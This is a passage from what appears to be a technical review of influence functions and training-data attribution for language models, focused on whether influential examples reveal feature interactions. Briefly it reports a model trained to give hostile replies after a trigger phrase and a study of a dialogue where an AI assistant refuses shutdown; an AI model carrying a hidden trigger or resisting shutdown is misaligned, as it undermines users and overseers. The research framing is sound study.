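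The harder problem in explaining a prediction is that someone has to choose the concept first. Kowal and colleagues partly address this in a small experiment. They trained a 33-million-parameter story-writing model to give hostile replies after a trigger phrase, then compared its internal features before and after this training. The comparison found new features without using the trigger or the target behavior, and influence scores for these features identified the responsible training examples with an average precision of up to 0.946. But the comparison requires the earlier model as well as the training data, and the planted behavior was very different from anything the model had done before.

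A concept could in principle stand for an interaction. If a direction represented "the same person does the encouraging in both sentences", it would combine voice and word order in one feature, and Concept Influence could rank the training examples that strengthened it. This is the most promising way to extend these methods to cases like the manager and the secretary. But a model can represent a property without using it to answer. Because the score replaces the loss with the strength of the concept, it doesn't measure whether or how the concept leads to the answer "entailed". Testing this would require changing the model's internal state along the direction and checking whether the answer changes.

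## Whether influential examples share the feature or only resemble the input

People who read the most influential training examples for a prediction look for what the examples have in common and infer that the model used it. If the top examples for the query about the manager and the secretary were mostly passives with reversed names, readers would conclude that the model relies on that combination. But an example can also rank highly because it resembles the query in a less relevant way, such as by mentioning a manager. The four views first disagree about whether the top examples tend to share the feature behind the prediction. Explaining a prediction by training examples works only if they do, and the sceptics doubt it.

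### Text search as a rival

Facts were a natural first test because it is fairly clear which training texts state a given fact. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) reviews the results. In 2022, Akyürek and colleagues fine-tuned a language model on facts it didn't already know, and BM25 was better than TracIn at finding the supporting examples. In 2025, Chang and colleagues introduced TrackStar, which also did worse than BM25 at retrieving texts that state a fact. The same year, Ruis and colleagues applied EK-FAC to models with 7 and 35 billion parameters. Documents that supported a fact appeared among the 500 most influential in only 30% to 55% of cases.

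BM25 compares words without using the model, so its success can't show what a model learned. It also doesn't show that the influence methods failed, because the texts that state a fact may not be the ones the model's answer depends on, as Yu and colleagues' retraining test suggests.

The difference may be even larger for reasoning. *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, by Ruis and colleagues, attributes reasoning to procedural knowledge, or knowledge of how to do something. A worked solution to one equation could teach a model the steps for solving another without containing the second equation's numbers or answer, so a search for that answer would miss the worked solution.

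The kind of resemblance also seems to change with the size of the model. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* ranked pretraining texts by their influence on a dialogue in which an AI assistant refuses to be shut down. For an 810-million-parameter model, the top 20 texts all shared short strings of words with the dialogue but had little or nothing to do with its subject. For a 52-billion-parameter model, the top texts shared few words with the dialogue but were about survival. In one, a spaceship's computer pleads with the crew to stay, and in another, a man is close to death in a desert.

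These examples are striking, but the researchers could search only a fraction of the pretraining data and didn't retrain either model. A story about survival may also closely resemble the dialogue in theme without containing whatever feature made the model refuse.

### Reversing the order of key phrases

In the same paper, the researchers reversed the order of key phrases in influential training texts and recomputed their influence scores for the same query. A text had a substantial influence only if phrases related to the prompt came before phrases related to the completion.

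In one case, the query asked the 52-billion-parameter model to translate an English passage about playing frisbee with a dog into Mandarin. The training text consisted of other English sentences, each followed by its Mandarin translation.

| Training text | Influence |
|---|---|
| Each English sentence before its translation | 0.116 |
| Each English sentence after its translation | 0.030 |
| Mandarin sentences only | 0.020 |

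The English sentences added 0.096 to the influence score when they came before their translations and only 0.010 when they came after. BM25 ignores order and would score the two bilingual versions the same, so the influence score measures more than shared words here.

Because the text alternates between languages, the reversed version still has an English sentence just before every Mandarin sentence except the first. But no Mandarin sentence translates the English sentence before it. The score therefore seems to depend on a relation between two sentences, which NLI also requires.

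One proposed explanation is that the model represents words it has already read starting from its lower layers, and works out the details of its next prediction in its upper layers. For the prompt "The first President of the United States was" and the completion "George Washington", a training text that puts Washington's name first would mainly change how the lower layers represent the name, not how the upper layers predict it.

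The formula for the score points the same way. At each position in a text, let $c$ be the input to a layer, which represents the context so far, and let $d$ be the gradient at the layer's output, which depends on the words the model has to predict. The gradient of the layer's weights at that position is $d\,c^\top$. K-FAC, the simpler version of EK-FAC, uses one curvature matrix $A$ for the inputs and another, $S$, for the output gradients. Without damping, a training position with values $c'$ and $d'$ adds

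$$(c^\top A^{-1} c')\,(d^\top S^{-1} d')$$

to the influence on a query position with values $c$ and $d$. The first factor compares the contexts and the second compares what the model has to predict. Because the factors multiply, a training position has much influence only if both match. Reversing a text separates the matching context from the matching prediction.

This is good evidence that influence scores can be sensitive to a combination of features in a training example, but it doesn't establish that they would work for the manager and the secretary. The researchers reversed a prompt and its completion. In the running example, both names are part of the input, and BERT reads the whole input at once. The researchers also left the query unchanged, so the test doesn't measure how the model's answer depends on the order of words in the query. They caution that the scores describe small changes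 around the trained model. A model might still learn to generalize across word orders during training in ways that the scores don't capture.

### Training with and without a property

Sindlinger and colleagues tested more systematically whether influence scores find the data that taught a model a particular property:

1. They removed every training sentence their filter identified as having the property. They trained one model on all the data and another, with the same starting parameters, on what was left.
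2. They tested both models on pairs of sentences, one correct and one incorrect, that differ only in the property. They kept the pairs for which the first model gave the correct sentence a higher probability and the second model didn't. On these pairs, the removed data apparently made the difference.
3. They ranked training sentences by their influence on each remaining pair and calculated precision, the share of the top ten that had the property.

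To focus the ranking on the property, they subtracted the influence on the incorrect sentence $s^-$ from the influence on the correct sentence $s^+$:

$$\Delta I(z) = I(z,s^+) - I(z,s^-).$$

The researchers trained GPT-2-style models on 68 million to 5.6 billion tokens. The table shows the results for the largest training set on four grammatical patterns. Guessing would give 50% accuracy.

| Correct and incorrect sentence | Accuracy, all data | Accuracy, pattern removed | Precision, K-FAC | Precision, TrackStar | Precision, gradient similarity |
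|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| There are few cars / There are all cars | 98% | 91% | 86% | 78% | 77% |
| I'm not playing anymore / I'm playing anymore | 86% | 54% | 51% | 45% | 35% |
| Which girls ran? / Which ran girls? | 59% | 45% | 50% | 15% | 37% |
| The boy hurt himself / The boy hurt herself | 75% | 50% | 30% | 20% | 12% |

Whether the top examples share the feature depends heavily on the feature. Of the influence methods, K-FAC did best on all four patterns, but most of its top ten examples for reflexives like "himself" contained no reflexive. BM25 had 100% precision on reflexives, but the design guaranteed this, because the two sentences in a pair differ only in the reflexive and the researchers counted every sentence containing a reflexive as having the property. BM25 roughly matched K-FAC on the "which" questions and did worse on the other two patterns.

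Many of the sentences without the property were still relevant. For example, "The boy hurt his knee" contains no reflexive but links "boy" to a masculine pronoun. Other influential sentences had only a negation or only a negative polarity item, a word such as "anymore" that normally needs a negation or a question.

The sentences that did have the property, however, often just repeated the relevant word from the query. Of the reflexive sentences that K-FAC found for the largest training set, 96% contained the same reflexive as the query. The top examples for "himself" therefore rarely included "herself", although the same rule covers both.

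Some of these figures are less exact than they look. A manual check found that the filter for the "which" questions caught only 62% of the genuine cases, and that 62% of the sentences it selected were genuine. A top-ranked sentence could therefore be counted as having the pattern when it does not, or the reverse.

Subtracting the influence on the incorrect sentence was essential for reflexives and polarity items, because far fewer of the top examples had the property when only the correct sentence was used. In a two-class task like NLI, the subtraction wouldn't change the ranking, because the gradients for the two labels already point in opposite directions. But to explain a sentence that a language model has written, someone has to choose an alternative sentence to compare it with, and the top examples may depend on that choice.

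### Facts that join two entities

Facts are a closer parallel to the manager and the secretary than most of these patterns, because a fact like "Paris is the capital of France" joins two entities. A sentence about only one of them doesn't state the fact. If influential examples share the combination behind a prediction, most of them should mention both entities.

Sindlinger and colleagues tested this with a benchmark of multiple-choice facts. They counted a fact as learned only if the model ranked the right answer first in all three wordings of the question. For each learned fact, they removed every sentence that named both of its entities. Earlier work had found that removing only these joint mentions doesn't fully prevent a model from learning a fact, so they also removed sentences that named just one of the entities if that entity had fewer than 30,000 mentions.

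Precision was at most 35% for a model trained on Common Corpus, a collection of openly licensed text, and at most 26% for one trained on Wikipedia. Among the ten most influential sentences for the Wikipedia model under K-FAC, 66% named only one of the two entities and 19% named both. A random sample would contain far fewer joint mentions, but most of the sentences on the list still don't connect Paris with France.

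The researchers give two explanations. The first is that sentences naming one entity are much more common than sentences naming both, and a model can learn from them which answers are likely in general. If Paris appears often in the training data, the model may favour "Paris" for any question about a capital. In that case the list is accurate, and the prediction depends partly on a main effect of the answer.

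The second explanation is that they scaled every gradient to the same length, which favours very short texts. About 22% of the top sentences had no finite verb, and most of these named one of the right entities, as in "Buenos Aires, October 23." To see why scaling has this effect, suppose each relevant entity adds 3 to a sentence's gradient in the query's direction, and every other token adds 1 in its own unrelated direction.

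| Sentence | Unscaled score | Length of gradient | Scaled score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 tokens, one relevant entity | 3 | $\sqrt{3^2+4} \approx 3.6$ | 0.83 |
| 40 tokens, both entities | 6 | $\sqrt{6^2+38} \approx 8.6$ | 0.70 |

Scaling puts the short sentence first, even though the sentence with both entities has twice its score without scaling. But omitting the scaling would bring back the problem of unusually large gradients.

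If the first explanation is right, the single-entity sentences taught the model something that it uses in its answer, whereas if the second is right, many of them rank highly because of how the researchers calculated the scores. Removing the top-ranked single-entity sentences and retraining would help to distinguish the two explanations, but Sindlinger and colleagues didn't do this. Their initial removal can't distinguish them because it often took out joint and single mentions together.

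The choice of queries adds further uncertainty. On Wikipedia, the model trained without the relevant sentences lost 261 facts that the full model knew, but it also got 158 facts right that the full model got wrong. Sindlinger and colleagues attribute the gains to competition between answers. For example, removing sentences about Warsaw can make the model more likely to answer "Prague" for the Czech Republic. Chance differences between training runs could also contribute, since each model was trained only once and the two saw their data in different orders. Some of the 261 losses may therefore be unrelated to the removed sentences, and in those cases we shouldn't expect influence scores to identify those sentences. Repeating the training with several random seeds would show how many facts change without any removal.

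### Removing sentences that lack the pattern

Low precision leaves open whether the other top-ranked sentences helped the model or were just noise. In *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026) investigated this for grammar. They call a sentence direct evidence for a grammatical pattern if it contains the pattern, and indirect evidence if it doesn't but still helps the model learn it. Patil and colleagues had earlier removed direct evidence for a range of patterns and found that models could still learn them, so some indirect evidence had to exist. Dai and colleagues used influence scores to look for it.

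They trained five small language models, each with 67 million parameters, on about 2.4 million sentences from Wikipedia. The models differed only in their random starting parameters. The study covered 15 grammatical patterns, tested with pairs of a grammatical sentence $x^+$ and an ungrammatical one $x^-$. To measure influence, the researchers needed a quantity that changes smoothly with the parameters, which accuracy does not. They used

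$$-\log\sigma(m), \qquad m = \log p(x^+) - \log p(x^-),$$

where $\sigma(m) = 1/(1+e^{-m})$. This loss falls as the model's preference for the grammatical sentence grows, and pairs on which the preference is weak or wrong have the most weight.

For each pattern and model, they ranked the training sentences with EK-FAC and excluded direct evidence with filters based mainly on Patil and colleagues' code. They then removed the 60,000 most influential remaining sentences, about 2.5% of the data, retrained the model with the same starting parameters and data order, and tested it on pairs they hadn't used for the ranking. For comparison, they instead removed either random sentences of the same length and similar word frequency, or the 60,000 sentences that shared the most vocabulary with the test pairs according to BM25. The table gives the average accuracy for six of the patterns.

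| Pattern | All data | Random removed | BM25 removed | Influential removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantifiers after "there" | 96.4% | 96.8% | 96.7% | 92.4% |
| "This sketch", not "this sketches" | 94.1% | 94.2% | 94.2% | 85.6% |
| Verbs that can be passive | 86.9% | 86.6% | 86.5% | 80.8% |
| "Ever" with "only" | 81.9% | 83.9% | 82.4% | 42.0% |
| Reflexives after a relative clause | 59.1% | 62.1% | 60.8% | 33.6% |
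| "Ever" in a question | 31.0% | 33.0% | 22.8% | 3.7% |

Removing the influential sentences lowered accuracy more than removing random ones for all 15 patterns in all five models. The extra drop ranged from 3.2 to 44.4 percentage points, with a median of about 12. Luo and colleagues had also deleted 2.5% of their training data and found no consistent effect, but they fine-tuned with a single pass through the data, while Dai and colleagues trained from scratch for 40 passes.

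Removing the evidence for one pattern lowered accuracy on that pattern by a median of 11.4 points and on any other pattern by a median of 0.3, so the influential sentences weren't just generally useful text.

Indirect evidence could matter more than direct evidence. One pattern requires a verb to agree with its subject despite a noun in between, as in "Boys that aren't disturbing Natalie suffer." Removing 60,000 sentences of direct evidence, 87% of all such sentences, lowered accuracy from 73.6% to 69.1%. Removing the same number of influential indirect sentences lowered it to 64.2%. For most other patterns, this comparison is impossible or less informative because there were too few direct sentences or the researchers removed a smaller share of them.

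### What the indirect evidence looks like

Dai and colleagues then checked what these sentences had in common with the pattern. The sentences shared only slightly more vocabulary with the test pairs than random sentences did, with BM25 scores 1.15 to 1.33 times the random sentences' average. They resembled the pattern much more in structure. To measure this, the researchers split each filter into its separate conditions and calculated the fraction of structural conditions each sentence met. For the 11 patterns where this measure was informative, the indirect evidence scored 1.3 to 62 times as high as the matched random sentences, with a median of 4.7.

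For example, the pairs for reflexives after a relative clause test whether "themselves" refers to the right noun in a subject such as "a lot of patients who can sell some couch". One of the most influential training sentences, "Several of ESPN's personalities also portray themselves", has a reflexive and a subject for it to refer to, but no relative clause.

The 4.7 figure combines several kinds of match, though. For patterns with "ever" and similar words, the structural condition requires just that the example contain "only", a negation or a question mark. For "this sketch", some of the indirect evidence contains the entire pattern. "Those products" counts as indirect only because "products" isn't on the filter's list of nouns. Dai and colleagues didn't check a sample by hand, so it is unclear how much of the indirect evidence is really direct.

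The two studies also draw the line between direct and indirect evidence differently. Dai and colleagues classify the sentence about ESPN's personalities as indirect evidence, but it would count as having the property in Sindlinger and colleagues' experiment, where any reflexive is enough. Readers therefore can't compare the studies' percentages without checking the definitions.

The share of direct evidence also depends on how far down the ranking one reads. For quantifiers after "there", direct evidence made up 90% of Dai and colleagues' top 100 sentences but only 15% of the top 60,000. The 90% figure is close to the 86% precision that Sindlinger and colleagues found in the top ten. For ten of the 15 patterns, the whole training set contains fewer than 60,000 direct sentences, so a list of that length must include sentences that are not direct evidence.

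The retraining results are strong evidence that the sentences affect the models' preferences, but those preferences may not reflect the grammatical rules in question. Accuracy on "ever" in a question fell to 3.7%, far below the 50% expected from guessing. The model apparently came to prefer the ungrammatical sentences, rather than just forgetting a rule. Dai and colleagues acknowledge that, for patterns the models hadn't learned well, removing the sentences may only shift preferences about the sentence templates.

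One such pair is "Should I ever join?" and "I should ever join." If the removed sentences included many questions, the model might now find "Should I" unlikely whatever comes next. That would be a main effect of question order. The grammatical rule is an interaction, because "ever" is acceptable in the question but not in the statement. To measure the interaction, we can subtract the same comparison without "ever":

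$$\log\frac{p(\text{Should I ever join?})}{p(\text{I should ever join.})} - \log\frac{p(\text{Should I join?})}{p(\text{I should join.})}.$$

If removing the influential sentences lowered this difference, they would have supported the rule itself. The accuracies in the table depend only on the first term.

### Learning a combination from its parts

Together, the two studies suggest that an influential example can have taught the model part of the combination behind a prediction without containing all of it. The earlier calculation for the product model gave a different result because that version of the model, $f = w\,ab$, had a single weight for the combination. Only examples with both features could change that weight, so a training pair with only its voice left had an influence of zero.

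Suppose instead that the model first detects the voice and the order separately and then multiplies the results:

$$f = (ua)(vb).$$

The weights $u$ and $v$ determine how strongly the model detects each feature, and both equal 1 after training. The model also uses $u$ for another task, where the right answer depends only on the voice. A passive sentence from that task contains no information about the order of names, but training on it strengthens $u$. On the query about the manager and the secretary, the slope of $f$ with respect to $u$ is $vab = 1$, so a larger $u$ also strengthens the answer "entailed". The passive sentence therefore has a positive influence on a prediction that depends on a combination of features it doesn't contain.

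This would explain why sentences with a reflexive but no relative clause, or a negation but no polarity item, can be influential. It might also apply to facts. A sentence about Paris alone could help a model represent Paris, which it needs to connect Paris with France. But the evidence for facts is weaker, because Dai and colleagues tested only grammar, and Sindlinger and colleagues didn't remove the influential single-entity sentences to see whether the answers changed.

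It also means that finding only partial matches among the top examples doesn't count against an interaction. It doesn't count in favour of one either, because the same passive sentence would also have a positive influence in the adding model, $f = -(ua+vb)/2$, where the slope with respect to $u$ at the query is $\tfrac12$.

Both retraining studies used small models. The largest had 356 million parameters, and Dai and colleagues' models had less than a fifth as many. Dai and colleagues' five runs per pattern make a chance result unlikely, but all five used the same corpus, architecture and data order. Even these experiments took about 5,700 GPU-hours, and larger models would need more. Dai and colleagues cite work by Khaddaj and colleagues in which changes to the training data affected small and large models in correlated ways, which gives some reason to expect similar results at larger scale.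 But if larger models draw on less literal matches, as the 52-billion-parameter model seemed to, the indirect evidence they use may be harder to recognize, and a filter based on parts of a grammatical pattern could miss much of it.

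## What a pattern among influential examples can prove about an interaction

The four views differ on what it proves when the top-ranked examples share the features behind a prediction. Suppose passive sentences with reversed names top the list for the query about the manager and the secretary. A model that multiplies voice and order could produce that list, but so could a model that adds them, because an example with both features gets credit for each. Han and colleagues' caveat that such a pattern isn't sufficient evidence applies here too. We can learn more by also checking the training examples that share only one feature with the query.

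### Comparing four kinds of training example

The running example is small enough to solve exactly. (The calculation is this reference's own, not a published result.) Take a model whose output is a weighted sum of fixed features, and fit it by least squares to a training set with equal numbers of the four inputs. Let $\phi(z)$ be the list of features of training example $z$, and $y_z$ its label. The features are uncorrelated and each has an average square of 1, so the Hessian is the identity matrix. The influence of $z$ on the query's output is then

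$$\frac{df(q)}{d\epsilon} = \bigl(y_z - f(z)\bigr)\;\phi(q)\cdot\phi(z).$$

The first factor is the residual, the label minus the prediction. The dot product measures how much the features of the query and the training example overlap.

The additive class of models has the features $(1, a, b)$ and can represent the adding model but no interaction. The larger class has the features $(1, a, b, ab)$ and can represent both the adding model and the product model. The table gives the dot products for the query, where $a = b = -1$.

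| What the training example shares with the query | Additive class | Larger class |
|---|---|---|
| Voice and order | 3 | 4 |
| Voice only | 1 | 0 |
| Order only | 1 | 0 |
| Neither | −1 | 0 |
| **Contrast** | 0 | 4 |

The contrast in the last row is the first row minus the second and third rows, plus the fourth. It is the pairwise effect computed from the training examples' features instead of the query's. In the additive class, sharing the query's voice raises the dot product by 2 whether or not the example also shares the order, so the contrast is $3 - 1 - 1 - 1 = 0$. The larger class can represent any four outputs, so it works like a table with a separate entry for each input. Changing one entry doesn't affect the others, so an example that shares only the voice has no effect.

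The equal numbers simplify the arithmetic, but the result doesn't depend on them. The contrast for the additive class is 0 whatever the proportions. In the larger class, the dot product (now including the inverse Hessian) for an example that shares both features is 1 divided by the fraction of such examples in the training set, and the other three dot products stay at 0. If 1% of the training pairs were passives with reversed names, the contrast would be 100.

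A pattern among training examples can show whether a model is able to represent an interaction. The evidence is in the examples that share only one feature. Examples that share both voice and order rank first in both columns, so someone who reads only the top of the ranking would see no difference.

### How a poor fit can imitate an interaction

An influence score also contains the residual, which can reverse the conclusion. Suppose we fit the additive class to the correct labels, $ab$. Any weight on voice or order helps with two of the inputs and hurts equally with the other two, so the best fit is to output 0 every time. The residuals then equal the labels:

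| Shared with the query | Residual | Dot product | Influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voice and order | +1 | 3 | 3 |
| Voice only | −1 | 1 | −1 |
| Order only | −1 | 1 | −1 |
| Neither | +1 | −1 | −1 |

The contrast of the influences is $3 + 1 + 1 - 1 = 4$, even though the additive model can't represent an interaction. The larger class, which includes the interaction, fits the labels perfectly, so its residuals, influences and contrast are all 0. With enough weight decay to shrink its output from $ab$ to $0.9ab$, its contrast rises to 0.36, but the same weight decay gives the additive class a contrast of 3.6, ten times as large.

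The correct label is the product of the two features, so examples that share only one feature with the query always have the opposite label. A comparison of features is therefore also a comparison of labels. Han and Tsvetkov avoided this problem for single tokens by comparing examples with the same label, but here no correctly labeled example shares only one feature with the query and has the same label. Their use of the cosine between gradients doesn't solve the problem either, because it removes the size of the residual but keeps its sign. The resulting contrast is $\tfrac43$ for the additive class and 1 for the larger class with weight decay.

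Dividing each influence by its signed residual recovers the dot products. Computing them directly from the gradients of the output is safer in practice, because dividing by a residual close to 0 magnifies any error. The log-odds loss that Yu and colleagues recommend for finding documents removes only the size of the residual, because the sign of the loss's gradient still depends on the label. Han and colleagues' scores include the whole residual.

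### Being able to combine features without doing so

Correcting for residuals leaves a harder problem, because the contrast can be nonzero even for a model that doesn't use the interaction. Suppose we fit the larger class to the outputs of the adding model, $-(a+b)/2$, instead of the correct labels. The fit gives voice and order a weight of $-\tfrac12$ each and $ab$ a weight of 0. This is exactly the adding model, and running it on the four premises gives a pairwise effect of 0. But the dot products are still 4, 0, 0 and 0, because they depend on which features are available and not on the weights, so the contrast is 4.

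The contrast therefore shows whether further training could change the model's output on this query without also changing it on premises that share only the voice or only the order. The larger class allows this, whatever the model has learned so far. In this example, a contrast of 0 rules out the interaction, but a contrast of 4 shows only that the model could have learned it.

A neural network's features aren't fixed in advance, which helps somewhat. The counterpart of $\phi(z)$ is the gradient of the output with respect to all the parameters, and the dot product of two such gradients is the neural tangent kernel. Deep learning theory usually defines feature learning as a change in this kernel during training (*Alternating Gradient Flows*, 2025). The features of a sufficiently wide network may hardly change (*Towards a Statistical Understanding of Neural Networks*, 2024). In that case the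 dot products are nearly the same before and after training, so their contrast can't show anything the network has learned. But the same paper reports experiments in which a network's features gradually aligned with the data.

A small extension of the running example shows how far this helps. Let

$$f = ua + vb + s\,t\,ab,$$

where $t$ is how strongly a hidden unit detects the combination and $s$ is how much the output relies on that unit. The interaction in the output has size $st$. The slope of $f$ with respect to $s$ is $t\,ab$, and the slope with respect to $t$ is $s\,ab$. If we leave out the Hessian, the contrast is $4(s^2+t^2)$.

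| The network | $s$ | $t$ | Interaction in the output | Contrast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Has no detector for the combination | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Detects the combination and uses it | 1 | 1 | 1 | 8 |
| Detects the combination but ignores it | 0 | 1 | 0 | 4 |

If training never builds a detector for the combination, the contrast stays at 0, which is an improvement on the model with fixed features. But a network that detects the combination for some other purpose still looks as if it used the combination for this prediction. This could easily happen with a pretrained model. McCoy and colleagues suspected that BERT encoded information about subjects and objects but didn't use it.

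The inverse Hessian can undo much of the improvement, so a cruder influence score might be less misleading for this purpose than an accurate one. Suppose the unused detector is weak, with $t = 0.1$ and $s = 0$. Without the Hessian, the contrast is 0.04. With the Gauss–Newton matrix and a damping term of 0.001, it is $4 \times 0.01/0.011 \approx 3.6$, because the inverse amplifies directions with small curvature.

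Some evidence suggests that the strongest directions in the kernel correspond to features that networks use. In *Feature Identification via the Empirical NTK*, Lin (2025) studied small networks that had learned modular addition (adding two numbers and keeping the remainder after division by a fixed number), where the answer depends on both numbers together. The kernel's strongest directions aligned with the wave-like features used by the networks' algorithm, which was already known. In Gemma-3-270M, a small pretrained language model, the kernel's strongest directions aligned with grammatical features better than the main directions of variation in the model's internal activity did. These results make it more likely that a feature in use will be prominent in the kernel. But to infer use from an influence pattern, we would also need to know that unused features aren't prominent, and Lin's comparison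 doesn't establish that.

Another approach measures how training changes a feature's relation to the output. *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) does this for a language model's refusals by estimating how each training pair changes a feature's coefficient in a regression. It separates changes that come through the feature's strength from those that come through the probability of refusing. For a feature that responds to requests to characterize religious and ethnic groups, harmful prompts paired with refusals and harmless prompts paired with compliance changed the feature's strength about equally. The refusals had a larger effect on the coefficient because they raised the probability of refusing more. The training pair that did most to link the feature with refusal was a refusal to "Identify the reasons why someone cannot speak English."

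One could add the product of two features to such a regression and trace which training pairs changed its coefficient. This would come closer to showing that the model uses the interaction than a list of influential examples does. But a regression coefficient describes an association, so the product might only correlate with whatever the model relies on.

### Finding a feature that nobody suspected

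We could calculate the contrast only because we knew to cross voice and order. Real sentences have many possible features, and 50 candidates make 1,225 pairs. Crossing the wrong features can also hide a real interaction. When we described the order of the names by $p$ for the premise and $q$ for the hypothesis, the correct label was $apq$. If a model has the features $(1, a, p, q, apq)$ and we cross only $a$ and $p$, the contrast is $4$ for training examples with the query's value of $q$ and $-4$ for the rest, so it averages to 0 over the two values of $q$.

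Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested whether explanations help people who don't know what to look for. They planted single features in images, so the task was easier than finding an interaction. Their models estimated bone age from hand X-rays, graded arthritis from knee X-rays, or recognized ten breeds of dog. They gave the training images of one class a text tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background.

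To check that a model had learned the planted signal, the researchers added the signal to new images that the model had assigned to other classes. They called the model spurious if more than 85% of these images switched to the class linked to the signal. For a normal model, the share that switched had to be below 10% for every signal and class. They then compared the explanations from the two kinds of model.

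To test influence functions, Adebayo and colleagues measured what share of the top-ranked training images had the same class as the test image. This share differed significantly between spurious and normal models when the test images contained the planted signal, and more of the spurious model's top-ranked images contained the signal too. Without the signal in the test images, the share couldn't be used to distinguish the models, so someone who hadn't thought of testing an image with a hospital tag would have had no warning. They add that the share could even give false confidence, since it rose in the spurious models.

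They also asked 200 people how likely they were to recommend the dog-breed models, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). About half of the participants had trained a machine-learning model before. Only some received a warning about possible spurious signals. The table gives the median ratings. SmoothGrad is a type of saliency map, and TCAV measures a model's dependence on a concept that the user names.

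| Explanation | Normal model, no warning | Spurious model, no warning | Normal model, warning | Spurious model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential examples | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |

People who saw influential examples gave the same median rating in all four conditions. Without a warning, they were more sceptical than people who saw only predictions, but they were equally sceptical of good and bad models. Only participants who had both TCAV and a warning clearly rejected the spurious models.

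This is good evidence against relying on people to notice an unknown artifact in a list of examples. It is weaker evidence about the influence scores themselves, because Adebayo and colleagues computed them on a linear model trained to imitate each network, not on the original network. The two models' outputs had a correlation of 0.87, so the linear model may have missed something.

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, reply that explanations can contain information that people overlook. For each of three planted signals, they trained 100 spurious and 100 normal networks to classify simple shapes. They used the explanations from 70 networks of each kind to train a classifier to detect whether an explanation came from a spurious network, then tested it on the other 60 networks. With influential examples from TracIn, the classifier was right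 80% to 89% of the time on one dataset and 68% to 87% on the other, compared with 50% for random guessing. It beat chance even on images that had no planted signal and belonged to an unaffected class.

The result shows that the influence scores changed when a network learned the signal. But the classifier had trained on labeled explanations from many networks with the same signal, so it didn't have to discover an unknown artifact. It also only identified a network as spurious, without naming the feature. A developer with one model and no labeled collection of similar ones couldn't use it. For research, Cardozo and colleagues reasonably conclude that better tools might extract the information that people miss.

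Influential examples can show much more once someone suspects a particular feature. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) describes an experiment in which researchers added a patch to some of the training pictures of dogs and varied the share that had it. As the share grew, the trained model misclassified more ships with the patch, and the highlighted parts of influential training pictures overlapped more with the patch. The researchers had themselves added the patch to the ships whose predictions they explained.

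### Changing the query and then the training data

The first step in establishing an interaction for the manager and the secretary is to measure the pairwise effect on the four premises of the running example. Han and colleagues also edited their queries, but only by adding a negation, which changes one feature instead of two.

To show that particular training examples produced the interaction, we also have to retrain the model. The obvious experiment is to remove every training pair that shares both features with the query and then retrain. What we measure afterwards matters, as the least-squares models show. With one of the four inputs missing, many choices of weights in the larger class fit the other three perfectly. The table uses the smallest such weights, which gradient descent reaches if it starts from zero.

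| Model | Output on the query | Pairwise effect |
|---|---|---|
| Additive class, all data | 0 | 0 |
| Additive class, passives with reversed names removed | −3 | 0 |
| Larger class, all data | 1 | 1 |
| Larger class, passives with reversed names removed | 0 | 0.75 |

The output on the query falls in both classes, and it falls further in the additive class, which has no interaction. Once the entailed passives are removed, the additive class can fit the other three inputs by treating the passive and the reversed order as two separate signs of non-entailment, which add up on the query. BERT did something similar when McCoy and colleagues left entailed passives out of its additional training data. A fall in confidence after removing influential examples, which Han and colleagues measured, therefore can't show that the model had learned an interaction, though the pairwise effect can.

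The pairwise effect in the larger class falls only to 0.75, because the model also learns the interaction from the other three kinds of training pair. Removing any one of the four kinds reduces the effect by the same amount. The model learns as much about how voice and order combine from an active premise with the names swapped as from a passive with the names reversed, even though only the passive influences the query's output. A list of influential examples for the output would therefore leave out three of the four kinds from which the model learned the interaction.

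This suggests computing influence on the pairwise effect itself, using the outputs on all four premises. In the larger class with weight decay, all four kinds of training pair then have the same positive influence, 0.09. A retraining test should remove equal numbers of each kind in turn, with several random seeds, and compare how much the pairwise effect falls. If passives with reversed names matter most, removing them should lower the effect most.

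It also explains why interactions don't fit well into the test that Sindlinger and colleagues designed. The test requires a property that particular training examples have, rather than one that emerges from many examples together. They acknowledge that this is an idealization, and that a model may acquire a property by generalizing from the property's parts.

Interactions between training examples, such as those Butler and colleagues found among images, don't show that the model combines features of the query. The ten copies in the earlier calculation interacted even though the model had only a single weight.

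### Planting a rule about pairs

With natural data, it is always somewhat uncertain which rule a model has learned. Bastings and colleagues removed that uncertainty by planting their own rules in the data, including one that depended on the order of two made-up words, but they used these rules only to evaluate methods that score the words in a query. A decisive test of influence methods would also plant rules, then compare the resulting model with a matched model that has no interaction.

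Each planted text could contain one of two made-up words for $a$ and one of two for $b$, with all four combinations equally common. The researchers would then assign labels at random, with the following chances of a positive label:

| Words in the text | Rule about the pair | Rules about single words |
|---|---|---|
| $a = -1$, $b = -1$ | 90% | 90% |
| $a = -1$, $b = +1$ | 10% | 50% |
| $a = +1$, $b = -1$ | 10% | 50% |
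| $a = +1$, $b = +1$ | 90% | 10% |

In log-odds, the single-word column is 2.2, 0, 0 and −2.2, which is a sum of two separate effects. The pair column is 2.2, −2.2, −2.2 and 2.2, which is a pure interaction. If both models learn their rules, they both give a query with $a = b = -1$ a 90% chance of being positive. The random labels also keep the residuals from vanishing, as residuals would in a model that fits its data perfectly. Before computing influence scores, the researchers would run each model on all four combinations to check that it had learned its rule.

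To test the method, someone who sees only the influence scores would try to identify which of the two models learned the rule about the pair. Guessing would be right half the time. Repeating the experiment with different seeds and different numbers of planted texts would show how reliable the method is. The person would be told which words to cross in only one version of the experiment, so the other version would test whether the method can help discover an interaction as well as confirm one.

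Another model should learn the single-word rules for this task and the pair rule for a different task that uses the same words. It could then detect the combination without using it on the query. If an influence method gives the same result for this model as for the one that uses the pair, the method is measuring what the model can represent rather than what it uses on the query.

Other experiments have used other parts of this design. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* varied how common a planted feature was, but planted only one. Among studies of influence methods, Sindlinger and colleagues come closest to the design, but they filtered natural text instead of planting rules. They also left for future work the properties that models learn from many examples together.
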